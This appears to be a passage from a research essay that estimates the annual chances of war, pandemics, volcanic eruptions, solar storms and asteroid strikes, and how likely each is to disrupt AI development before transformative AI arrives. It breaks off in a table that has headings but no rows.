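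### Has great-power war become rarer?

Nuclear war would most likely grow out of a conventional war, which could delay AI even if it never turned nuclear. In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war had declined. The economist Michael Spagat describes the decline in Pinker's account as uneven, reversible and mostly after 1945, with trade and strong states among its causes.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought the long peace could be luck. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports that he counted an average of two systemic wars, the kind that engulf the major powers, per century over the past five centuries, or 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 70 years without such a war is 24%, and it falls below 5% only after about 150 years. Smaller conflicts had not declined steadily. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes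 his finding that the rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the idea on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. He assumed that wars always started at the same average rate, one every 1.91 years, and that their sizes always followed the same power law. Under the fitted power law, a war at least ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare, so a few enormous wars dominate the death toll and long quiet periods between them are normal. He then simulated many histories by keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the record.

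Between 1940 and 2003 there were five large wars, which Clauset defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. In his simulations, periods at least that peaceful occurred 62% of the time. He also estimated a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one such war every 161 years.

Clauset detected no change in how often large wars begin, but his test could easily miss a real improvement. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards, and he calculated that this lower rate would have to last about another century to become statistically significant. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, instead searched for the date when the pattern of battle deaths most likely changed, and found 1950. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* describes a second search that also found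 1950, and another study that found a shift only when it measured deaths relative to world population. Clauset objects to that measure because population has grown so fast that almost any series divided by it will appear to fall.

Spagat makes a different criticism of Braumoeller, that he extended his power laws to wars hundreds of times larger than any on record to warn of annihilation. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for wars that large. The dispute was still open when *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) proposed dating the change by combining battle deaths with the frequency of certain words in texts, an idea from Pinker.

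The evidence makes a decline in great-power war since 1950 plausible, but it is too weak to assume that there won't be another. Over ten years, Braumoeller's rate implies an 18% chance of a systemic war, and Clauset's implies about a 6% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War. Both rates are based mostly on data from before nuclear weapons existed, and these weapons may make such wars rarer.

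### The situation in late 2026

Conditions have worsened since the 2024 survey. Bunn (2026), who teaches nuclear policy at Harvard, notes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. China has more than tripled its nuclear force, accepts no limits on it and holds no strategic talks with the United States. In 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, the first fighting on that scale between nuclear-armed states. Bunn also thinks the wars of 2025 and 2026 have made Iran more likely to have nuclear weapons within ten years.

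Leaders still have very little time to assess a warning. In 2024 Williams and colleagues asked experts to assess reforms that included ending American and Russian "launch-on-warning", the readiness to fire before incoming missiles land. An adversary could also put its nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. Participants in the Carnegie workshops thought that if it went on alert at all, there was a 40% to 45% chance that it would do so before another 100 people had died.

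In late 2022, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, as cited by the Carnegie Endowment. Russia withdrew from Kherson before Ukraine could trap its troops, so the estimate was never tested. Bunn gives the same figure for a threat to Crimea.

These events justify a higher estimate than in 2024, though perhaps not a much higher one. The treaty's expiry date was public, and China was already expanding its arsenal, so forecasters had probably allowed for both. The fighting between India and Pakistan was more surprising, but it ended without nuclear use, and the median expert thought a serious conflict between them would raise the global risk by only 40%. Raising the experts' estimate of the annual hazard by half, to 0.36%, would be a fairly large response to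 these events.

### Does the AI race make war more likely?

Several forms of competition over AI could lead to war, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Automated warfare would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so the United States and China could both expect to win. If a rival's AI could soon find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, that country might also fear losing its ability to retaliate, which is the danger Cotton-Barratt described.

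That fear is the basis of the argument for a preventive strike. Suppose a rival's AI project has probability *p* of giving it lasting dominance, which would mean a loss of *L* for the other country. A strike would stop the project with probability *s*, but the war that follows would bring an expected loss of *C*. Striking makes sense only if *spL* is greater than *C*. Against a nuclear power, *C* could be as large as *L*, and the strike would then be a mistake because *s* and *p* are both less than one. Covert sabotage is more tempting because its expected loss is much lower.

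In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this temptation. They argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centers if necessary. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hoped the threat would discourage anyone from trying.

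One weakness of the analogy is that dangerous progress in AI may be harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so a rival might act too early, too late or against a harmless project. Developers could spread their computers over many sites, and sabotage would not erase what their researchers know. The victim might also retaliate, in which case the policy would have caused the war it was meant to prevent. If sabotage did work, it could delay transformative AI without a war.

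Others doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and some analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. If either view is right, *p* is lower. Rendall and colleagues answer that leaders who wrongly fear a first strike may still be quick to launch in a crisis. But they also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that advanced AI could reduce the risk of war by helping to monitor arms agreements or by making states' promises to each other binding.

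Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) uses "preemption" to mean deploying advanced AI before a rival does, not attacking the rival. A simplified case illustrates its central result. Suppose that deployment has probability *r* of causing a disaster that does harm *D* to every country, and that otherwise the first country to deploy gains *V* and the other gains nothing. If its rival is going to deploy anyway, a country can expect (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD* from going first and −*rD* from waiting. The difference, (1 − *r*)*V*, doesn't depend on *D*, so even a much worse disaster would not give the country a reason to wait.

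Tan's result depends on the rival deploying no matter what. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Neither result gives a probability of war, and the countries in Tan's model choose only when to deploy. But if coming second is worth nothing, a country that is falling behind also has a strong motive to attack.

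Nobody has measured how much an AI race adds to the risk of nuclear war. If it doubled the risk, which is about the effect experts expected from an invasion of Taiwan, their 2.4% estimate for a nuclear catastrophe over ten years would rise to about 4.8%. Most of the increase would probably come shortly before transformative AI, when a decisive lead seemed close, so assuming a constant annual risk would overstate the danger early in the race and understate it near the end.

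## How likely is a severe pandemic?

Unlike nuclear wars, pandemics have happened often enough for researchers to estimate their frequency from historical records. The simplest method is to count them. *Pandemic risk*, an analysis of expected losses from influenza, lists six influenza pandemics since the 1700s, or roughly one every fifty years, that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of humanity. Counting works badly for the deadliest pandemics because a few centuries of records contain so few of them. Researchers therefore fit a curve to epidemics of all sizes and use it to estimate how rare the largest are.

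Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments cut many later epidemics short. They knew the duration and death toll of 182 epidemics. Of the rest, 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each and 105 had no recorded toll. They measured each epidemic's intensity in deaths per thousand people in the world per year. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7, compared with 0.33 for Covid-19 up to July 2021.

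According to their fitted curve, the share of epidemics with an intensity of at least *i* is

*H*(*i*) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.4(*i* − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.4).

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics with an intensity above 0.001, equivalent to about 8,000 deaths a year today. For *i* = 5.7 the formula gives about one epidemic in 285, and for *i* = 0.33 about one in 38. Among the most intense epidemics, those ten times as intense are only about five times as rare.

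The annual risk also depends on how many epidemics begin each year. If *n* begin, and each has a chance *H* of reaching intensity *i*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *H*)^*n*. Marani and colleagues averaged this over 2000 to 2019 and found a 0.11% annual chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918, or one every 877 years, and a 0.8% chance of one as intense as Covid-19, or one every 129 years. The number of new epidemics per year has varied ninefold since 1600. If environmental change tripled the current number, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would occur about once every 292 years.

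These figures include a 2023 *PNAS* correction, *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. The original paper estimated that a pandemic like 1918's would recur every 400 years and one like Covid-19 every 59 years. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* gives a 2% annual chance of another pandemic like Covid-19, which comes from the original paper and is more than twice the corrected figure.

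Even the corrected figure may be too high for a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19. It is based on the 3.5 million deaths that countries had reported by July 2021. The World Health Organization later estimated that 14.8 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than past trends would predict. By that estimate, Covid-19 was almost three times as intense as the reported deaths imply, and on the fitted curve a pandemic of that intensity happens about once in 270 years.

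### Simulated pandemics

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) reached much higher estimates in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a working paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times. The program picks where each outbreak starts and how infectious and deadly it is, then models its spread using the world's population, travel and medical preparedness. The main results cover influenza and new coronaviruses.

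Madhav and colleagues put the chance of another pandemic like Covid-19 at 2% to 3% a year, or 18% to 26% over ten years. In their simulations, this is the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 22 to 35 million people. Countries had reported only about 6.5 million Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2022, and the simulated risk of a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths is higher, at 4.5% a year. Some of the disagreement about the chance of another Covid-19 therefore comes from different estimates of how many people Covid-19 killed.

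| Source | Event | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as Covid-19 | 0.8% |
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as the 1918 pandemic | 0.11% |
| Madhav and colleagues | Over 10 million deaths | 4.2% |
| Madhav and colleagues | Over 100 million deaths | 0.6% |
| *Pandemic risk*, citing an insurance model | Influenza on the scale of 1918 | 0.5–1% |

Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there’s a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023) reports that the company Airfinity put the probability of such a pandemic by 2033 at 27.5%, or about 3.2% a year. This is near the top of the range for Covid-19.

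For a pandemic like that of 1918, the two academic estimates are closer than they appear in the table. A three-year pandemic of that intensity would kill about 140 million people today. Madhav and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic that large between 0.3% and 0.5%, roughly three to four times Marani and colleagues' estimate.

Neither method is clearly better. The historical curve is based on data from before antibiotics and mass air travel. The simulations include modern conditions, but outsiders cannot check them fully because much of the data and code is proprietary. Madhav and colleagues consider their results a lower bound because they left out accidents, attacks and unknown diseases, and because animal viruses seem to be infecting people more often. They also left out future improvements in vaccines and disease surveillance, which would reduce the risk.

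### Why the uncertainty is so large

In the simulations, 1.4% of outbreaks killed more than 50 million people each, and those few outbreaks caused 68% of all deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The deadliest outbreaks are also the ones with the least data, and a small sample usually makes them look rarer than they are. When Madhav and colleagues added past outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses to their data in chronological order, the estimated size of the worst outbreaks kept growing. That could mean that the sample had been too small, that outbreaks were getting worse, or both.

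The annual probability of a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 is hard to estimate from a single example. If only one such pandemic had happened in 400 years, the best estimate would be 0.25% per year, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.006% to 1.4%. Fitting a curve to smaller epidemics narrows this range, but the result is reliable only if the largest pandemics follow the same curve.

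The published intervals are much narrower than the real uncertainty. The original paper by Marani and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years for a pandemic like that of 1918, and the corrected estimate of 877 years is far outside it. The interval allowed for errors of up to 50% in the historical records, but not for the kind of mistake that the correction fixed. The simulation study's intervals reflect only random variation among simulated years, not uncertainty about how people would behave in a pandemic much worse than Covid-19, when governments might stop the spread with drastic quarantines or societies might break down.

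### Laboratory accidents

Accidents have infected laboratory workers many times. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. A few led to outbreaks, including one of smallpox in Britain in the 1970s and three of SARS in Asia in 2003 and 2004, but none became a pandemic. Whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident is disputed. If it did, the historical rate of such pandemics is higher than the estimates below suggest.

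The biosafety researcher Lynn Klotz estimated the risk from 14 laboratories that were working with modified bird flu viruses in 2017. Klotz used accident reports from 2003 to 2017 to estimate a 0.3% annual chance that a given laboratory would release a virus. For all 14 over five years, the chance of a release was 15.8% and the chance of a pandemic was about 2.5%, or 0.5% a year. These figures assume that about one release in six would cause a pandemic, which cannot really be tested against the historical record. Cohen and colleagues think the total risk is higher because Klotz covered only one kind of research and the number of high-security laboratories has grown since.

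In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) started from a detailed American risk assessment that put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They multiplied this by four, assuming that a quarter of the research was American, and doubled it to include deliberate misuse, giving 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Without the doubling, the range for accidents is 0.008% to 0.4%, slightly below Klotz's figure.

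Cheap precautions could lower the risk considerably. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, one infected laboratory worker started an outbreak of at least 50 infections 42% of the time. Testing workers weekly cut this to 20–30%, depending on how accurate the tests were and how soon infected workers isolated.

### Deliberate release

Past attacks are a poor guide to a deliberate pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 recorded or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, but most happened before the treaty banning such weapons, and none caused a global pandemic. Attacks by terrorists and criminals usually killed nobody. Estimates of the likelihood of larger attacks therefore have to combine judgments about how many people could carry one out, how many would try and how often they would succeed.

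*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) estimates a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic caused by an attack by an individual or very small group, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.1%. These figures exclude attacks by states, which have far more resources but also have reason to fear infecting their own people.

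*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100, and a 5% chance that a natural one would. The survey was informal, and nothing in the historical record supports a figure as high as 10%. But engineered pandemics could be deadlier than past ones, because people can choose or alter a pathogen for its deadliness, which evolution has no particular tendency to do.

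### How much does AI add?

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%. The participants then considered how various AI capabilities would change the risk:

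| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would keep their most advanced models proprietary and make them harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers and orders. The experts thought this combination would remove most of the added risk. That depends on wide adoption, and some developers already let anyone download capable models.

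Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But a written test may be a poor measure of whether someone can do the laboratory work.

The nonprofit Active Site examined that question in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, including several without their usual biological safeguards, while the others had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed all three main tasks. Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Virologists were the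 least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change seems right, because the trial had only about four successes in one group and five in the other, so it could have missed a real benefit from AI, and AI has improved a great deal since. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

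Righetti's model gives a similar increase. If AI taught laboratory skills to many more science graduates and also helped with planning, and there were no new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% without this help and 0.6% with it. The model is only partly independent support for the survey, because Righetti also worked on the survey and used forecasting data in the model.

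AI companies also publish evaluations of whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. *AI and biological risk* describes those that Anthropic and OpenAI released with Claude 4 and GPT-5 in 2025 as the most thorough up to that point. Such evaluations can justify stronger safeguards, but they do not estimate the annual chance of an epidemic, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and whether anything else would stop them.

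AI could also make pandemics less deadly by helping researchers design vaccines and treatments or helping health agencies notice outbreaks sooner. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, writing about biotechnology in general, thought that advances in medicine and surveillance could lower the chance of extinction from disease by many orders of magnitude, though other advances could raise it. But even if AI designs a vaccine in a day, people would still need time to test, manufacture and distribute it, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. For the next few years, safeguards on AI models and DNA orders will probably protect against an attack better than faster vaccine design.

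### How severe would a pandemic have to be?

AI research continued through Covid-19, which killed about 0.2% of humanity in its first two years, so a pandemic would probably have to be considerably worse to cause a long setback to AI research. If a pandemic killed 100 million people, a little over 1% of humanity, and the risk were evenly spread, an AI company with 1,000 employees would lose about 12 of them. Those deaths would be terrible but would not in themselves end the company's research.

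In a severe pandemic, the number of people who stay home from work could matter more than the number who die. If a disease killed one in ten of the people it infected, many engineers, electricians and truck drivers would refuse to go to work, even if quarantines eventually kept the death toll low. A disease that mostly killed people of working age would also do more damage than Covid-19, which mostly killed old people.

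In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, a natural pandemic that kills roughly 100 million people or more has a 5.8% chance of occurring over ten years. The corrected historical curve gives about a 1.1% chance of one as intense as the 1918 pandemic. The closest forecasts for engineered pandemics come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which used a higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median forecasts are about 0.4% per decade among experts and 0.1% among superforecasters. If AI raised those figures fivefold, as the experts in the 2025 survey expected for much smaller epidemics, they would become about 2% and 0.5%.

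## How likely are giant eruptions, solar storms and asteroid strikes?

Giant eruptions, solar storms and asteroid strikes have left traces in ice, rock and old magnetic measurements that go back much further than any record of nuclear crises or laboratory accidents. Estimates of how often they happen therefore depend less on expert judgment. Their effects on a modern economy are much less certain, because the largest events all happened before modern industry existed.

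### Volcanic eruptions

Volcanologists rank eruptions on a scale where each step up means about ten times as much erupted material. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia was magnitude 7. A magnitude 8 eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometers.

A large eruption also sends sulfur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms a haze that cools the ground for several years. Some of the sulfur falls on the polar ice and leaves a layer that researchers can date. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, examined three ice cores from Greenland and three from Antarctica, covering 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They identified 85 eruptions that left sulfur at both poles, and estimated that 69 of these released more sulfur than Tambora. They could not match the layers at the two poles for 8,000 of those years, so the 69 eruptions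 happened over about 43,000 years, an average of 1.6 every thousand years. Three eruptions affected the climate at least as much as a magnitude 8 eruption of Taupo in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago.

| Eruption | Evidence | Number per thousand years | Chance in a year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 | Ice cores | 1.6 | 0.16% | 15% |
| Magnitude 7 | Geological deposits | 0.3 | 0.03% | 3% |
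| Magnitude 8 | Ice cores | 0.07 | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| Magnitude 8 | Geological deposits | 0.01 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The ice-core rates are five to seven times the geological ones, probably because geologists have missed many older eruptions. But sulfur is an imperfect measure of an eruption's size, since some magma contains more of it. Sulfur causes the cooling that ruins harvests, so the ice cores are the better guide to crop failure. The amount of ash depends on how much material erupts, and by that measure the true rate could lie anywhere between the ice-core and geological rates. The ice-core rate does not seem peculiar to the last ice age, because about five eruptions in the past 2,500 years released at least as much sulfur as Tambora.

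In *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, Cassidy and Mani estimate about a one in six chance of an eruption with significant global effects this century. Mani told the University of Cambridge that the figure for magnitude 7 came from ice cores, so this is not an independent estimate. In a *Nature* article described by CSER, a Cambridge center for research on existential risk, the two volcanologists called the world "woefully underprepared" for the effects on supply chains, climate and food.

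The 1257 eruption of Samalas in Indonesia was larger than Tambora's. Lin and colleagues link it to years of unusual temperatures, a longer drought in North America and famine. A similar eruption today would probably affect AI development indirectly, through food prices, export bans and political crises. Rich countries could outbid poor ones for food, so the places that build AI would suffer less than most.

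Ash would do more direct damage, but over a smaller area. It can short-circuit power lines, clog the filters that keep fabs and data centers clean, and ground the aircraft that carry chips. Location would therefore matter a great deal. A magnitude 7 eruption in southern Japan could cut off materials and machines that fabs worldwide depend on, while one in the Andes might hardly affect them.

### Solar storms

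A solar storm begins when the sun throws out a cloud of magnetized gas. If the cloud hits Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long power lines. Physicists measure a storm's strength by how much it weakens the magnetic field near the equator, in units called nanotesla.

The best-known solar storm, the Carrington event of 1859, disrupted telegraphs around the world. Recent work cited in *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) puts its strength at about 950 nanotesla, although older estimates were nearer 850. The same paper gives at least 834 for a storm in 1872 and about 907 for one in 1921. No storm since 1921 has been as strong as any of these three. The storm of May 2024, the largest in two decades, reached 412, according to *A Pileup of Coronal Mass Ejections Produced the Largest Geomagnetic Storm* (2024). In July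 2012 the sun produced an eruption comparable to the one in 1859, but it missed Earth.

Estimates of the chance of another storm like that of 1859 differ more than tenfold. The physicist Pete Riley published the most widely quoted estimate, 12% per decade, in 2012. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2015), in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics*, estimated 1.13 such storms per century. The paper *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles* estimates about one every 151 years, from a longer but coarser magnetic record. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, gave two estimates. Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, gave the lowest.

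| Source | Chance over ten years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | |
| Love and colleagues | 11% | 4–21% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
| *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles* | 6% | |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.9% | 0.5–1.9% |

Estimates differ partly because researchers fit different curves to weaker storms. A power law and a lognormal curve can both describe ordinary storms reasonably well, but the power law implies that extreme ones are much more common. Switching between the two changes Riley and Love's estimate by a factor of more than three.

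The estimates also differ in how they treat timing. Most researchers assume that the risk is the same every year. Moriña and colleagues found that strong storms come in clusters, so the risk falls as a quiet period goes on. In their model, the chance of going *t* years without a storm like that of 1859 is

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/1,544)^0.68].

An exponent below 1 means the risk falls over time, rather than staying constant as it would with an exponent of 1. By 2018, 159 years had passed since the Carrington event, so the chance of another in the following ten years was 1 − *S*(169)/*S*(159), or about 0.9%.

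That estimate is probably too low. The formula implies an average gap of about 2,000 years between such storms, yet three of roughly this strength happened in the 62 years from 1859 to 1921. That would be a remarkable coincidence even if storms cluster. Moriña and colleagues fitted their model to measurements that began in 1957, so their data include none of the three. The two storms since the Carrington event of 1859 imply a rate of about 1.2 per century, or an 11% chance per decade, although two storms are very little evidence. Riley and Love warn that the sun may be entering a quieter period, in which case their figures would be upper limits. A chance of 3% to 11% per decade seems defensible.

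### How much of the grid would a solar storm destroy?

Power grids run on alternating current, but a solar storm adds a nearly constant current that large transformers cannot handle well. The transformers overheat and place an extra load on the grid that can make its voltage collapse. In March 1989 a storm brought down the Hydro-Québec grid in about ninety seconds and cut off more than six million people. Most of the equipment survived, so the outage lasted only about nine hours. If a storm burned out many transformers, parts of the grid could be without power for months.

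The advocacy group Resilient Societies (2017) considered roughly 2,000 to 2,500 of the largest American transformers vulnerable to damage or total loss in a severe solar storm. NERC (2012), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, expected a voltage collapse and the loss of only "a limited number of vulnerable transformers".

Later models are closer to NERC's view. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) simulated currents in 10,464 American substations and estimated how many transformers would overheat. In the simulation, a once-in-a-century storm cut off power to about 4.1 million people, a little over 1% of Americans. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024) found that a once-in-10,000-years storm would leave about 1% of people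 in Europe and North America without power for months or years.

Neither model is conclusive. Oughton and colleagues left out voltage collapse and failures that spread across the grid, so they consider their result a lower bound. The correlation between their simulated currents and measurements from May 2024 ranged from 0.70 at one site to almost zero at another. Rivers and colleagues extrapolated to 10,000 years from 37 years of data from one station in California, and they published their reviewers' warning that some regional results could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

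Some evidence also suggests that such models exaggerate overheating. In *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*, Verma, Bor and colleagues (2026) applied a similar model to Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. They estimated that 339,000 people, about 4% of the population, would be at risk of losing power in a once-in-a-century storm, and that 323,000 were at risk in the storm of May 2024. No such blackout happened in Virginia that month. The researchers based their failure curve on a current of 75 amps. American rules require engineers to check a transformer for overheating at that level, but it would not necessarily destroy the transformer.

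The highest estimates of economic losses from solar storms assume a blackout. One study cited by Verma and colleagues estimated worldwide losses of $2.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion, but it assumed that the worst-hit areas would lose 10% of their electricity and that replacing transformers would take a year. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that a new large transformer took 5 to 16 months to arrive, or longer when demand was high. Demand is high now, partly because of data centers, and the wait would be even longer if many utilities ordered replacements at once.

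Grid operators have time to reduce the damage, since even a very fast cloud of gas takes most of a day to reach Earth. New Zealand's operator disconnected selected lines in May 2024, and measurements and modeling suggest that this reduced the currents in its transformers. But disconnecting the wrong lines can push the currents elsewhere. In one of the plans that Verma and colleagues tested, isolating three substations increased the losses in 10 of 12 simulated storms.

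The main danger to AI is a long blackout in a region with many data centers. Backup generators can cover a nine-hour blackout like Québec's, but few sites could run on them for months. Taiwan's fabs are less exposed, because the currents that solar storms induce are usually strongest nearer the poles. If a storm like that of 1859 has a 10% chance per decade, and one in ten such storms would do lasting damage to the grids that supply most AI computing, the risk to AI is about 1% per decade. Judging by the models, one in ten is more likely too high than too low.

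### Asteroid strikes

Craters and asteroid counts show that large impacts are rare. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits Earth once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across once every 6 million years. These rates imply a 0.02% chance per century of an impact of the smaller size and about a 0.002% chance of the larger. An impact that released enough dust and sulfur to severely disrupt photosynthesis would happen only about once every 15 million years.

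Those averages overstate the danger in the coming decades, because astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. If each undiscovered asteroid is no more likely to hit Earth than the average one that size, the chance of such an impact this century is about one in 100,000. Comets from the outer solar system add a little to this risk, since astronomers may see them only a year or so before they arrive. Ord, as quoted by Cassidy and Mani, puts the existential risk from volcanoes at 100 times that from asteroids and comets combined.

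Many smaller asteroids remain undiscovered, and one a few hundred meters across could destroy a city or a whole region. It would have to hit one of a few places to stop chip production directly, such as Taiwan, which covers about 0.007% of the Earth's surface. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a less direct route, in which a country mistakes a small impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates.

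### What humanity's survival can show

Adding up the known natural hazards leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by asking how high the total risk of natural extinction could be, given how long humans have survived. If the annual rate of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. With an annual risk of one in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so that limit is less certain. Counting the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the 10% limit to one in 870,000.

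The researchers also tested whether the survivorship bias described in *Anthropic Shadow* could undermine this argument. They modeled several ways early humans could have become capable of science. If this depended on a single chance event, the bias raised the limits by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the event was. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would usually have done so early, so they would have a short history. The argument fails only if science almost always takes about 200,000 years to develop, which the researchers found implausible.

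The limit applies to extinction and is a poor guide to the risk of disasters that people survive. At the ice-core rate, humanity has lived through about 320 eruptions of Tambora's size or larger in 200,000 years. If a solar storm like the one in 1859 comes once a century, humanity has also lived through about 2,000 such storms, and almost all were harmless because there were no power lines. The argument also holds only if a hazard is no more dangerous now than it was in the past. That may be true of the risk of extinction, since people now live almost everywhere, but it is clearly false of the risk to chip production, which depends on electricity, air freight and a few factories that did not exist a century ago.

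### Climate change

Climate change alone is unlikely to stop AI development in the next few decades, because warming is gradual enough for companies to add cooling, find other water supplies or build elsewhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a roughly 1% chance of 20 degrees of warming, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable, but that much warming would take much longer than a few decades.

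Before transformative AI arrives, climate change matters mainly because it makes other disasters more likely or more harmful. Heat and drought can ruin harvests in several regions at once, which would leave less food in reserve if a volcano erupted, and shortages can contribute to unrest and war. Environmental change may also make severe pandemics more frequent by bringing people into contact with more animal viruses. Forecasters of war and pandemics have probably allowed for some of this already, so adding a separate figure for climate change would count part of the risk twice.

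## What is the chance that a catastrophe comes first?

The chance that a catastrophe comes first depends on both the annual hazard and how long transformative AI would otherwise take to arrive. A constant hazard of 0.5% a year adds up to a risk of about 1.5% over three years and about 22% over fifty years.

Suppose that transformative AI would arrive exactly *t* years from now if nothing interrupted it. With a constant annual hazard *h*, the chance that a catastrophe happens first is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*, as in the calculations for nuclear war. Nobody knows *t*, so each possible value has to count in proportion to its probability *p*(*t*):

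*P* = Σ *p*(*t*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*].

The Σ adds up the results for every possible arrival date, each weighted by how likely that date is. For example, if AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 24, *P* is halfway between the results for those two dates.

| Annual hazard | AI in 3 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
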